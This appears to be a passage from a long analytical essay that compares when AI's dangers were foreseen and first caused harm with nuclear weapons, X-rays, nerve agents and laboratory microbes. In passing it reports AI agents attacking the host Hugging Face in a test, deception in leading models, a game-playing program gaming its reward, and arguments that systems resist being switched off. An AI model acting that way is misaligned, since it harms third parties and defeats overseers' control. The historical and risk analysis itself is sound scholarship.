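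The asteroid comparison seems to help Narayanan and Kapoor's opponents as much as it helps them. Astronomers who see a 2% chance of an impact act on it before the asteroid arrives. Narayanan and Kapoor want more research on AI risks, but they oppose drastic restrictions based on this one. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the "AI 2027" scenario, objects to setting risks aside because they are speculative or not immediate enough. It also rejects the prediction that advanced AI will spread slowly.

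The essay is also of limited use for comparing AI with weapons, because Narayanan and Kapoor exclude military AI, which they say involves classified capabilities and needs deeper study. The exclusion is reasonable, but it leaves out the uses of AI that most resemble nuclear weapons. For accidents with civilian AI, they prefer a comparison with nuclear power, which never had an arms race. They also list the theft of model weights, which can happen before release, among the shocks society should prepare for.

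Kapoor and Narayanan describe another limit in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026. They say their argument about slow diffusion applies to jobs but not to misuse, because an attacker doesn't have to wait for an organisation to change how it works. The danger from misuse depends instead on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new capability, and on how well society has prepared. They also estimate that the public gets access to frontier capabilities within a few months at most, which leaves defenders little time.

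Kapoor and Narayanan were answering the journalist Derek Thompson, who asked in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026) whether AI is normal. By their account, he agreed with them about jobs but thought AI's risks were abnormal, because it can develop dangerous abilities that even its developers don't know about. They respond with the history of the internet. For a while, 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines, but defenders recovered through better testing, faster repairs and rewards for people who reported flaws, and governments didn't have to restrict access to computers. Kapoor and Narayanan don't expect the AI transition to be smooth either, and they think poorly defended schools, hospitals and power grids are at real risk. On cyberattacks, they and Thompson disagree mostly about whether defenders can keep up, and much less about whether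 the danger comes late.

### Gradual progress and downstream harm

Amar Bhidé, a Columbia University professor who studies innovation, writes in a Taipei Times column (2025) that AI evolved gradually over many decades before ChatGPT, as trial and error showed where it could and could not outperform people. In his view, chatbots merely created the illusion of a new breakthrough. He argues that the willingness of businesses and consumers to develop and use new technologies matters most, wherever the research comes from.

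He reported that ChatGPT had a million users within five days and 300 million weekly users two years later. That growth is gradual only if measured from long before 2022. He also said that language models had been worse than useless for his own research, but later models have made that judgement outdated.

Bhidé (2021) argues in *Note on Productive Knowledge* that transformative products come from a long accumulation of ideas, "not a single bound". One of his examples is the aeroplane. Sir George Cayley described the principle of the fixed wing in 1809, and inventors experimented with gliders, engines and propellers for 94 years before the Wright brothers flew.

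The same history includes an early death, though the note isn't about risk. Otto Lilienthal, who made the first well-documented series of gliding flights, broke his neck in 1896 when his glider stalled. He died seven years before anyone built a working aeroplane, so slow progress doesn't rule out early harm. Slow progress did give later inventors time to learn from his work, and the accident endangered only Lilienthal, who had chosen to fly.

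In a September 2026 article for War on the Rocks, Gibbons also says that AI's harm comes late. Nuclear weapons kill directly, but AI's harm "occurs downstream when individuals use deployed models for malicious ends at scale". Gibbons still wants institutional limits on the executives who decide when to release a model, stricter security for tests, and possibly delays before release.

The same article recounts the July 2026 test in which OpenAI's agents attacked the AI model host Hugging Face. The harm occurred before release and involved no malicious user, so Gibbons's statement holds for misuse but not for loss of control. Sceptics at the University of Sydney blame the attack on a gross failure of security governance at OpenAI and see no emerging superintelligence in it. They may be right about the cause, but the danger still arose in the laboratory, as it does when a security failure lets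 a virus escape.

If an internal test counts as a deployment, the claim that harm comes from deployment is true almost by definition, but it no longer supports rules that begin only when a product reaches the public.

Such an incident was still hypothetical in June 2023, when Afina and Lewis wrote that there was "no hard scientific evidence of an existential and catastrophic risk posed by AI". The month before, scientists and industry leaders had compared AI with nuclear war. Afina and Lewis worried that such fears were distracting people from documented harms, especially to ethnic minorities and people in developing countries. They still wanted researchers to consider the larger risks carefully as evidence came in.

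Some evidence has come in since, including the deception in leading models and the attack on Hugging Face. Gibbons also notes that Anthropic first shared its model Claude Mythos 5 with a limited group, so that trusted users could fix security weaknesses before attackers could exploit them. This evidence shows that some steps in the feared scenarios can happen, which was largely a matter of argument in 2023. None of it amounts to a catastrophe or proves that one is coming.

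Afina and Lewis also set a demanding standard of evidence. They accept the nuclear danger because of what happened at Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but nobody could have met that standard before August 1945, including Szilárd, who was right about the danger in the 1930s.

### Predicting harm from the technology itself

If hard evidence comes too late, people have to rely on foresight, and some critics doubt that such foresight is possible. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the philosopher Seth Lazar examines their doubts and defends anticipatory ethics, the attempt to identify a new technology's moral problems early enough to change its design. He thinks the most compelling objection is that such work slips into technological determinism, the belief that one can reliably predict a technology's overall effects from its internal properties alone. Those effects also depend on the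 society that receives the technology and on the new uses people find for it.

Lazar thinks much of the theory of existential risk from AI is deterministic in this sense. Some of its supporters believe that superintelligence would end human life whatever the world was like when it arrived, unless a profound discovery came first. The same mistake appears in less dramatic forecasts. Early writers about the internet expected it to trap people in echo chambers simply because it could do so, but the reality was much more complicated.

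Lazar's remedy is to stay within a "technological horizon", the range of possible worlds that people can reasonably understand from today's AI systems and institutions. One looks within that range for features that make particular harms or benefits more likely, without predicting how everything will turn out. For example, one can say that an AI agent with access to its user's bank account gives fraudsters a new target, without forecasting the future of banking. A warning about superintelligence is harder to defend this way, and Lazar leaves open whether radically transformative AI lies within the horizon.

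Lazar also explains why a good warning can look mistaken in hindsight. Researchers showed early on that machine-learning systems used to make decisions about people could discriminate against minorities. The damage has so far been less severe than readers of that research might have feared, and he gives the researchers some of the credit. Such cases complicate any historical comparison, because a danger that people foresee and prevent has no harm date.

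Lazar also doubts that AI will always spread slowly. The companies that carry out or finance AI research control software throughout the economy, so a new model can reach billions of people in an ordinary update. By 2010, Facebook could turn a research advance in predicting clicks into a service for 700 million users within months. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that making software available isn't the same as getting people to use it, because people need time to change their habits. That is a good answer about productivity, but it is less reassuring about a harm that requires only one determined user, or a fault that takes effect as soon as the update is installed.

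### Four questions of fact

A critic can't simply combine the two cases. If nuclear technology was dangerous early and AI becomes dangerous late, then the two differ, and AI is safer at the start. The cases are compatible on early warning, because people can foresee a danger decades before it arrives. They conflict on early harm and pre-release risk, because AI can't resemble both the laboratory virus and the electric motor in the same respect. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* tries to keep both comparisons by likening AI's worst possible outcomes to nuclear risk and its typical effects to those of earlier computing. That may well be right, but it doesn't settle when the worst dangers begin.

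Supporters of the claim and both groups of critics disagree about four matters of fact:

1. Did people foresee AI's dangers earlier than those of other technologies? Ord's remark suggests that AI has no special claim to early warning. The critics of anticipatory ethics would ask how much anyone really foresaw, and how much was luck.
2. Did the technology do serious harm before people used it widely? METR expects this of AI and sees precedents in dangerous biology, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect most harm to follow deployment.
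3. Did the danger arrive suddenly, or did people have time to learn? Bhidé relies on trial and error, which needs time. AI Impacts' *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* accepts that nuclear weapons were a staggeringly abrupt advance, but warns against inferring that AI will be one too. *Three Lenses* suggests checking whether simple trends still predict how well new models perform, and whether schools, labour markets and the law can adapt within years or are overwhelmed within months.
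4. Did binding rules come before or after the harm? Musk told the governors that rules normally come afterwards and that AI needs them sooner. Narayanan and Kapoor think the usual approach can work. They point to steamboats, mines and meatpacking, where companies competed at the expense of safety until regulation made them bear the costs. They also cite the stock market's "flash crash" of 2010, which automated trading may have helped to cause and which led to new limits on trading. But the Hague delegates had adopted their ban before anyone dropped a bomb from an aeroplane, so rules have not always waited for harm.

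## Whether the danger was foreseen earlier for AI

Turing's and Wiener's warnings support the view that AI's dangers were foreseen unusually early, while Szilárd's warning about nuclear weapons counts against it. Comparing these warnings requires looking at their content as well as their dates. A vague warning names a bad outcome, such as machines taking over. A specific warning also gives a mechanism, meaning the steps by which the technology would lead to the harm, so that other people can check those steps and perhaps block one of them. Vague warnings are easy to make, and with enough novelists writing about new technologies, almost every technology will have had one.

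### Nuclear weapons

H. G. Wells wrote about atomic bombs in his 1914 novel *The World Set Free*. His bombs are quite unlike real ones. Each is small but burns indefinitely, leaving old battlefields uninhabitable. AI Impacts isn't sure that Wells was trying to prevent anything, since people often write novels for their own sake. He could hardly have described the right mechanism, because nobody discovered the neutron, which sets off a real atomic bomb, until 1932. Szilárd read the novel that year, and in 1933 he thought of the mechanism it lacked, a neutron chain reaction.

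His idea was a chain reaction. If one neutron could make an atom release two, those two could strike two more atoms and release four, and the number would keep doubling. About eighty doublings would reach every atom in a kilogram of uranium. The War Office declined to keep his 1934 patent secret, but the Admiralty agreed to in February 1936.

This warning was more specific than Wells's, but it was conditional. In *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, Grace asked Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, why other physicists took so little interest. He answered that the patent described a chain reaction that would follow if some nuclear process took in one neutron and released more than one, and Szilárd had no evidence that such a process existed. Szilárd expected something like artificial radioactivity, in which a neutron makes a stable atom radioactive, and didn't imagine that a nucleus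 could split. Several of the reactions he proposed could never have worked. Wellerstein calls him half crank and half visionary, and wonders whether visionaries differ from cranks only in later turning out to be correct.

Chemists in Berlin supplied the missing step in December 1938 by discovering fission. According to *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022), only Szilárd and the Soviet physicist Lev Landau had thought of a neutron chain reaction in the previous six years. Enrico Fermi, Frédéric Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer each saw the possibility within about a week of the news of fission becoming public in January 1939. Szilárd had lost his long lead in the physics, but he was still ahead in having spent years thinking about what to do.

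Weart's *Scientists with a secret* describes a scheme that Szilárd proposed in 1935, under which physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries would share dangerous results only among themselves. Szilárd described the Collingridge dilemma 45 years before Collingridge's book when he predicted that many people would think it "premature to take some action until it will be too late".

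When Szilárd raised the possibility of a chain reaction again in early 1939, Fermi replied "Nuts!" Both men thought they were being conservative, Fermi by playing down a remote possibility and Szilárd by assuming that the reaction would work and taking every precaution. Much of the present argument about AI is the same disagreement, and more evidence about the technology doesn't resolve it until the danger is close.

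The secrecy campaign nearly succeeded. Fermi disliked it but agreed to hold back his Columbia University group's results. Leading British physicists promised support, and Niels Bohr went along despite doubting that fission could produce a devastating explosion. Under the plan, scientists would still send their papers to journals to establish who had made each discovery first, but the journals would delay printing them.

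The plan failed in Paris. Szilárd had written to Joliot-Curie in February and mentioned that a cable might follow. No cable came for weeks, so the French team assumed he had given up. They doubted that everyone would keep to an unprecedented pact promoted, as far as they knew, by two refugees on the fringes of Columbia. A mistaken American press release also made them think the main result was already public. In April they published an estimate that each fission released between three and four neutrons. The true figure is about 2.5, but either number is enough for a chain reaction. Scientists in Britain and Germany soon alerted their governments.

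Even an early, specific and widely known warning can get little serious thought. Badash (1986), in *Nuclear Fission*, found that the prospect of a hugely destructive bomb was common knowledge in 1939, but that few people analysed what it would mean for science or international relations.

### Artificial intelligence

AI's counterpart to Wells is the English writer Samuel Butler. In "Darwin among the Machines", a letter to a New Zealand newspaper in 1863, he argued that machines were evolving faster than people and would one day rule them, and he called for people to destroy every machine. Two years later he published another letter, which treated machines as extensions of the human body that could help people evolve. He returned to the threat in his satirical novel *Erewhon* (1872). Butler wrote before computers existed, and it is hard to tell how seriously he meant any of it.

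Turing (1951) gave the idea a more serious basis in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for a BBC radio programme. He expected thinking machines to take control at some stage, because they would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to each other, and he referred his listeners to *Erewhon*. This is only part of a mechanism, since it explains why machines might become more capable than people but not why they would act against anyone's wishes.

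Vice quotes a 1949 essay by Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines). Wiener warned that every degree of independence people give a machine is "a degree of possible defiance of our wishes". The essay stayed unpublished for more than sixty years, so almost nobody read the warning at the time. Wiener returned to the subject in a speech to American scientists in late 1959. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist* reproduces a newspaper report headlined "Machines That Think Held Evil".

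The speech became an article in *Science* in May 1960. Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, warned that learning machines might develop "unforeseen strategies at rates that baffle their programmers". One of his examples was a machine that learns to fight wars by playing war games. If the rules for winning the game differ from what a country wants, the machine may win on points while sacrificing everything the country cares about, even its survival. *Norbert Wiener's Paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, collects this and similar passages because they closely resemble later writing on AI risk.

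People could check this mechanism, and half a century later they observed it on a small scale. In 2016 OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game that awarded points for hitting targets along the course. The program learned to circle and hit the same few targets repeatedly, scoring well without finishing the race.

Arthur Samuel of IBM, who had written a draughts program that improved with practice, replied to Wiener in *Science* that September. "A machine is not a genie", he wrote (quoted in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*). He argued that a machine has no will, and that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's own or follow from them by rules the programmer specified. But the war machine in Wiener's example needs no will to do harm, because the harm comes from following its rules exactly. Samuel's reply works better against Turing, who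 did imagine machines taking over. It is also partly out of date, because developers no longer specify the rules that a neural network follows.

Samuel did not change his mind. In later comments on Wiener's work, in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, he called the worry about automation an obsession, though he feared that recent developments would have made it much worse. Wiener put part of the blame on people. When U.S. News & World Report's *Machines Smarter Than Men?* asked him whether computers might get the upper hand, he said the danger was real and was "essentially intellectual laziness". By October 1964, the fear was familiar enough for a business magazine to run a long feature on it, *Will the computer outwit man?* (Burck, 1964), which opens with the sorcerer's apprentice and Frankenstein's monster.

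Wiener had explained how a machine could pursue the wrong thing. In 1965 the British statistician I. J. Good added an explanation of how one could become too capable to correct. He reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual task, so a machine that surpassed people at every such task could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

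Burden et al. (2023), in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, regard nearly everything before 2000 as speculation, however influential it became, and date rigorous work to the 2000s. Stephen Omohundro argued that a system with almost any goal would tend to protect itself and acquire resources, because both help it to succeed. Later researchers analysed a system with an off switch. If the system places too little value on being switched off, it will resist, and if it places too much, it will try to provoke people into pressing the switch. If it is indifferent, it may take large risks and get itself switched off unless the outcome is excellent. These warnings are much more precise than Good's but also much more recent.

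### What the founders of AI wrote

The founders of the field said nothing comparable at the start. *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955), which gave the field its name, asked the Rockefeller Foundation for $13,500 so that ten men could spend two months studying how to make machines use language, form concepts and "improve themselves". The full text, including the four proposers' individual research plans, does not mention danger, risk or misuse.

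Some passages in the proposal come close to discussing the danger. Self-improvement, the process behind Good's intelligence explosion, is one of the seven listed topics, and the proposal calls the existing schemes for it "worth further study". Marvin Minsky described a machine that learns by trial and error to satisfy a criterion of success. Wiener worried about this kind of machine, but Minsky didn't ask what would happen if someone chose the wrong criterion. Nathaniel Rochester did consider a machine misbehaving. He wrote that if a program ran a random instruction every 10,000 steps, the result would probably be chaos, until the machine tried something forbidden or stopped itself and "the experiment would be over".

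The lack of warnings in a grant application is weak evidence, because people asking for money seldom dwell on what could go wrong. The four men may have discussed the dangers elsewhere. But Szilárd was also looking for support in the 1930s, and he mentioned explosives in his letter to the Admiralty. As far as their proposal shows, AI's founders did not warn of disaster at the stage when a nuclear pioneer did. For the argument from the builders' warnings to hold, the reverse would have to be true.

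### Quantum computers and mirror bacteria

Both of these histories concern machines that could kill, whereas an early warning about quantum computing concerned privacy. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor, then at Bell Laboratories, proved that a large enough quantum computer could quickly find the factors of very large numbers. RSA, one of the most widely used methods of encryption, is secure only because ordinary computers can't do this in a reasonable time. Anyone with such a machine could read messages that people had assumed were private.

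No quantum computer existed when Shor announced his result. In 2001 researchers used a tiny one to factor 15 into 3 and 5, and no machine has yet come close to breaking the encryption in everyday use. Shor's result may be the most specific early warning of all, because it gave the whole mechanism as mathematics and only the engineering was missing. It also implied a remedy, which was to find codes that don't depend on factoring, and cryptographers have had decades to work on them.

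The warning about mirror bacteria is much newer. Many of the molecules of life come in left-handed and right-handed forms, like gloves, and living things use only one form of each. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout. In December 2024, 38 scientists, some of whom had worked towards making such cells, warned in *Science* that immune systems might fail to recognise them. The viruses that kill ordinary bacteria also couldn't infect them, so they might spread unchecked through people, animals and plants. The scientists thought building one was at least a decade away and asked colleagues not to try. At meetings in Paris and Manchester in 2025, participants discussed how far to restrict the research leading up to it.

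AI is therefore not the only field in which insiders gave specific warnings years before a working version existed. The biologists' warning came at a similar stage to Szilárd's and is better founded, because they already understood the chemistry. It is too soon to tell whether they were right about the danger. If nobody builds a mirror bacterium, there may never be a harm date to compare with the date of their warning.

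### Counting the years

The table gives the number of calendar years from each warning to an early and a late demonstration date. For AI, the early date is 1956, when the Logic Theorist, often called the first AI program, began proving theorems.

| Warning | To the earlier date | To the later date |
|---|---|---|
| Wells, 1914 | 28 years (first reactor, 1942) | 31 years (first bomb test, 1945) |
| Szilárd's patent, 1934 | 8 years | 11 years |
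| Physicists after fission, 1939 | 3 years | 6 years |
| Butler, 1863 | 93 years (Logic Theorist, 1956) | 149 years (image-recognition contest, 2012) |
| Turing, 1951 | 5 years | 61 years |
| Wiener, 1960 | 4 years too late | 52 years |
| Good, 1965 | 9 years too late | 47 years |
| Shor, 1994 | 7 years (factoring 15, 2001) | More than 30 years and still running (breaking real encryption) |

Whether Wiener gave more notice of the danger than Szilárd depends on the end date chosen for AI. Wiener gave nearly five times as much notice as Szilárd if the period ends in 2012, but none if it ends in 1956, because his warning came in 1960. One could also end the period in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, on the grounds that Wiener was warning about machines that act against their makers' wishes. He would then have given 66 years' notice. If the warnings are really about superintelligence,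 the period has not yet ended.

The comparison depends just as much on how specific a warning must be. If Butler counts, so does Wells, and so perhaps does Pierre Curie, who suggested in his 1905 Nobel lecture, forty years before the bomb, that radium could become very dangerous in criminal hands. By that standard, AI's danger was still foreseen further in advance. But if a warning must describe a complete mechanism, the two technologies look much alike. The nuclear warning then dates from 1939, six years before the bomb, and AI's arguably from Omohundro's 2008 paper, four years before the 2012 contest and fourteen before ChatGPT.

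The gap between a warning and the technology it concerns depends on how slowly the technology arrived as well as how early someone gave the warning, so a long gap doesn't prove unusual foresight. I. J. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine before 2000. His warning seems so early partly because he expected the machine too soon.

The claim that AI's dangers were foreseen earlier is therefore true of vague warnings but false, or at least can't be shown, for specific ones. AI had an unusually long period in which people could have prepared, but few did.

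### A survey of foresight

Individual cases are easy to pick to suit an argument, so a systematic search would be better evidence. The closest to this is AI Impacts' *Preliminary survey of prescient actions* (2020), which continued the project's search for past efforts that resembled AI safety work. That search had already found Szilárd's case.

The project collected 20 leads by searching the internet, asking friends and colleagues, and offering a bounty. One researcher spent about 30 minutes on each and scored it from 0 to 10 on seven criteria, where a high score meant a close resemblance. The overall score was a weighted average:

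| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| Years in advance | 20 |
| Little feedback while developing a solution | 10 |
| Complexity of the prediction | 5 |
| Novelty of the threat | 3 |
| Severity of the threat | 2 |
| Little concern among scientists generally | 2 |
| Solution useful only for this threat | 2 |

The first two criteria make up about two thirds of the total. The researcher also scored two cases that earlier studies had examined in depth. Szilárd got 7.24, and the 1975 Asilomar conference on genetic engineering got 5.70. Of the new cases, antibiotic resistance scored highest, at 7.11, followed by Open Quantum Safe, a project to develop encryption that quantum computers can't break, at 6.80. The supposed "missile gap" between the United States and the Soviet Union scored lowest, at 3.22. A 2006 conference on quantum-resistant encryption got no score because the researcher could not find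 enough information in 45 minutes. The researcher concluded that no new case was clearly as prescient as Szilárd's, but that six were worth further study.

The order of the cases means little. The researcher gave a low and a high estimate for each, and the high one was 80% larger on average. More than half of the cases had a high estimate above Szilárd's score, and all but four had a low estimate below Asilomar's. The paper also has small errors. The scores in the text for Asilomar (5.6) and the missile gap (3.0) don't match the table of results, and the text mentions six promising cases but describes five. None of this affects the main finding.

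The top score among the new cases, Alexander Fleming's, is a bigger problem. Fleming, who discovered penicillin, warned in his 1945 Nobel lecture that careless use could breed resistant microbes. The survey dates this warning more than 20 years before the first documented cases of penicillin-resistant bacteria. That is roughly right for pneumococcus, a common cause of pneumonia, but doctors had already reported resistant staphylococci in patients in 1942. If the survey credited Fleming with 20 years' notice when he gave none, correcting this would take about three points off his score under its own formula and move him from just behind Szilárd to near the bottom.

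The scores also don't measure whether predictions were correct. *The Population Bomb*, a 1968 book that predicted mass famine, scored 5.99, higher than Asilomar, although the famines didn't come as predicted. Preparations for religious apocalypses scored 4.88. Leaving out accuracy is reasonable in a survey of how people act under uncertainty, but it means a high score isn't evidence of good foresight.

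The average score for feedback was 3.8, and no case scored above 7, which means that people nearly always had more chances to learn than the project had expected. Planners preparing for a storm like Hurricane Katrina could study earlier hurricanes, and Switzerland learned from other countries' wars as it prepared its mountain defences. AI Impacts offers two interpretations. Feedback may be common everywhere, in which case people working on AI will probably get some too. Or AI may be unusual, as those who expect only one chance to control a superintelligence believe.

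The survey can't show which of these readings is right, because it scored only other technologies, not AI. It does give some reason to distrust first impressions, since several cases seemed to offer little feedback until someone examined them for half an hour.

### Whether the warnings helped

Early warning is useful only if people can act on it, and Szilárd's record is mixed. Grace later studied him in detail for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on risks from advanced AI, and MIRI's *New report* (2015) summarises her conclusions. Szilárd made several important predictions that came true. It's unclear whether he meant his patent to keep the idea secret or to bring it to the military's attention, and Grace judged that it did neither. His later secrecy efforts probably slowed the German project somewhat, but that may not have mattered much because the Germans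 fell far behind for other reasons.

The best evidence in favor of secrecy comes from 1940. Fermi and a colleague found that carbon absorbs hardly any neutrons, so graphite, a form of carbon, could be used to build a reactor. Szilárd asked Fermi not to publish. Fermi lost his temper, but a senior colleague at Columbia took Szilárd's side, and the result was kept secret. German scientists later measured carbon's absorption wrongly and turned to heavy water, which they could never get enough of. Weart thinks publishing the result might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

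Ord gives a reason for doubt. Soviet physicists published a correct finding about graphite in a leading American journal that same year, and the countries that needed it seem not to have noticed. A paper by Fermi might have attracted more attention. Secrecy also alerted Soviet scientists, who realised that the Americans must be working on a bomb when the names of well-known physicists began to disappear from the journals.

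A harsher judgement is that Szilárd's alarm led to the bomb being built sooner. In August 1939 he and Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt that Germany might build one. Fear of a German bomb then drew many scientists into the American project, which at its peak in 1944 took about 0.4% of the country's economic output. But Germany had decided against an all-out effort in June 1942, so the Americans had no competitor. Without the scientists' alarm, the argument goes, the United States would not have made this effort during the war and would have struggled to justify the cost afterwards. Nuclear weapons might then have arrived as much as a decade later, perhaps after Stalin's death, when international control would have had a better chance.

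The popular account supports this. Physics World's *Leo Szilard* says that the letter to Roosevelt eventually led to the Manhattan Project. Wellerstein disagrees, saying in Grace's interview that the letter produced only a small committee to fund experiments, and that a similar committee would probably have appeared anyway. The real turning point was a British report of 1941, which concluded that a bomb might not be very hard for the United States to build. The American committee's chairman filed the report away, and a physicist from the British project had to visit to press the case in person. Ord's spending figures support Wellerstein's view. The American programme spent $15 million in the three years before September 1942 and $1.8 billion in the three years after.

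Wellerstein's account suggests that the letter did little to hasten the bomb, but it is weaker evidence that scientists' alarm in general had little effect. The British effort also began with warnings. The physicist George Thomson alerted his government after reading the French results in 1939, and two refugee scientists in Britain, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, wrote a secret memorandum on how small a bomb could be. If many people had the same fear at once, Szilárd's absence would have changed little. Scientists' fears plausibly hastened the bomb, but the case that Szilárd's in particular did so is weak.

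Something similar may have happened with AI. As Burden et al. recount, Yudkowsky founded his institute, now called MIRI, in 2000 to build a safe superintelligence, and only later turned to the problem of making one safe. OpenAI's founders also cited the danger of advanced AI when they started the company in 2015, and it later released ChatGPT. In both fields, some of the people who took the warnings most seriously decided they should build the technology first. A specific warning makes this more tempting, because readers learn from it that the technology is feasible as well as dangerous. Ord counts the mere fact that an atomic bomb could work among the most important secrets of the war.

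### What would settle the question

In a fair test, researchers would choose the demonstration dates and decide how specific a warning has to be to count before they looked for any. They would then search equally hard in every field. People interested in AI risk have combed Victorian newspapers for early doubts about machines, but it is far from clear that anyone has done the same for industrial chemistry or the telephone.

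The search would also have to include the false alarms that historians tend to forget. Several raters could independently score the warnings of Turing, Wiener and Good alongside those of Szilárd and Shor, without knowing how each case turned out. Hiding the outcomes would be difficult because any educated rater has heard of Hiroshima, but the raters could work from the original documents with names and dates removed. Szilárd's patent might score much lower if the raters did not know about fission.

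## Whether research and first versions did harm before wide use

Injuries are easier to compare than warnings. Historians can argue over whether Wiener or Szilárd foresaw more, but nobody disputes that a chemist accidentally poisoned himself in a German laboratory in January 1937. Early harm does not set AI apart, because the research and first versions of earlier technologies also hurt many of the people who built them and, in several cases, people who lived nearby.

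### X-rays and the atomic bomb

Röntgen announced his discovery of X-rays at the end of December 1895. Many laboratories already owned the right kind of tube, so physicists, doctors and showmen were making X-rays within weeks. In April 1896 John Daniel of Vanderbilt University reported that a colleague's hair had fallen out three weeks after an experiment on his head. People who tested tubes on their own hands developed burns and ulcers, because the rays cause no pain at the time and the damage appears later. Clarence Dally, who tested tubes for Thomas Edison, lost both arms and died of cancer in 1904. In 1936 German radiologists put up a monument in Hamburg to 169 people killed by X-rays and radium. Patients also suffered burns, so the harm soon reached people other than the experimenters. But X-rays spread so fast that there was hardly any stage before wide use.

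The Manhattan Project kept its technology secret, and its first victims were its own staff. In September 1944, ten months before the first bomb test, an explosion at an experimental uranium plant in the Philadelphia Navy Yard killed two men. Two Los Alamos physicists, Harry Daghlian in August 1945 and Louis Slotin in May 1946, each accidentally set off a brief chain reaction while working by hand with the same plutonium core. Daghlian died after 25 days and Slotin after nine. A guard and seven colleagues also received doses in the two accidents, but nobody outside the laboratory did. But fallout from the July 1945 bomb test drifted over ranches and villages in New Mexico, and the army had neither warned the residents nor moved them.

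The gravest risk of the atomic bomb project, a fusion reaction that would spread around the planet, turned out not to exist. In the summer of 1942, Edward Teller, working in a group led by Oppenheimer, realised that an atomic explosion would be hotter than anything before it on Earth. He wondered whether the heat could start such a reaction in the nitrogen of the air or the hydrogen of the sea. Ord points out that, if it could, a single secret test could have killed everyone before the public knew the project existed. Oppenheimer took the problem to his superior, Arthur Compton, who later recalled thinking that it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to run such a risk.

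Hans Bethe and others in the group checked the calculation at once and found that Teller's assumptions had been far too pessimistic. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the full argument in a secret report dated August 1946, a year after Hiroshima. They concluded that hot air would always radiate energy away faster than the reactions could supply it, so the reactions would die out. They also admitted that the argument was complex, had little experimental support and deserved more work, and they gave no probability. Compton reportedly told the novelist Pearl Buck in 1959 that he would have stopped the project if the odds had been worse than about three in a million. Bethe denied that there had been any such odds, because he thought igniting the atmosphere was impossible.

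Wartime secrecy prevented any outside review of the calculation. Ord observes that it received less external scrutiny than an ordinary academic paper. The scientists also had a strong motive to find that the bomb was safe, because they feared that Germany would build one first. Ord suggests that the project could at least have set up a second team to work independently on the problem, and a "red team" to make the best case for stopping. German physicists had a similar worry about fission. Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, recalled that Werner Heisenberg would not say for certain that a chain reaction could be controlled.

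Ord doubts that the Americans managed this risk well, and cites the Castle Bravo test of a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll on 1 March 1954. The designers expected the bomb to release as much energy as 5 million tons of TNT, but it released three times that because they had treated one ingredient of the fuel as inert when it wasn't. They had spent longer on this calculation than the wartime group spent on the one about the atmosphere, and they knew more about fusion. The comparison isn't exact, since the Bravo team was trying to estimate the yield accurately, whereas the wartime group was looking for an upper limit and made assumptions that exaggerated the danger. Still, the test shows that some of the best physicists in the world could get a question of this kind badly wrong.

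Ord calls the result a "minor international incident", which seems too mild for the harm this test did. Its fallout reached about 240 Marshall Islanders, 28 American servicemen and the 23 crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, whose radio operator died that September. Nearly all of these people had no part in the weapons programme.

### Nerve agents

Gerhard Schrader produced tabun, the first nerve agent, in December 1936 while trying to make better insecticides for the German chemical company IG Farben. The following month, a tiny spill left him and an assistant short of breath and with failing eyesight, and they took about three weeks to recover. German law required companies to report discoveries of military value, so the army soon learned about tabun.

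Schrader's research turned a civilian technology into a military one, although he had no wish to make a weapon. He learned how toxic tabun was when he inhaled it and was hurt, within weeks of discovering it. Germany produced about 12,000 tons during the war but never used it in battle. Accidents at the main factory killed at least ten workers within a few years of the discovery. Iraq became the first country to use tabun in battle, against Iran in the 1980s, nearly half a century after Schrader discovered it.

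### Microbes that left the laboratory

Biologists have the longest record of being harmed by their own research. Georg Gaffky first grew the typhoid bacterium in 1884, and a German survey later traced typhoid infections among laboratory workers back to 1885. In 1951 Edward Sulkin and Robert Pike published the results of a questionnaire sent to about 5,000 American laboratories. They counted 1,342 infections, 39 of them fatal, and only about a third of the infections had been reported in print. By 1976 Pike's worldwide list had grown to 3,921 cases. In more than four-fifths of them, people had worked with a microbe and fallen ill without anyone noticing an accident.

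Most of the victims were staff, but infections sometimes spread further. In 1973 a technician caught smallpox in a London laboratory, and two people visiting another patient in the technician's hospital ward caught it and died. Five years later smallpox killed Janet Parker, a photographer who worked on the floor above a smallpox laboratory in Birmingham.

Research may have caused the influenza outbreak of 1977, which killed 700,000 people by one rough but often-quoted estimate. A strain that had disappeared in the 1950s came back, first in China and the Soviet Union and then around the world. Influenza viruses normally change from year to year, but this one was almost identical to samples from about 1950, so somebody had probably kept it in a freezer. It mostly infected people under about 26, who were too young to have been exposed to it before. Some scientists suspect a laboratory escape,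 while others think it more likely that researchers were testing a live vaccine that still caused disease. Either would be a case of harm before wide use, since a vaccine on trial is also unfinished. The World Health Organization thought a laboratory accident unlikely at the time, and the cause is still unsettled.

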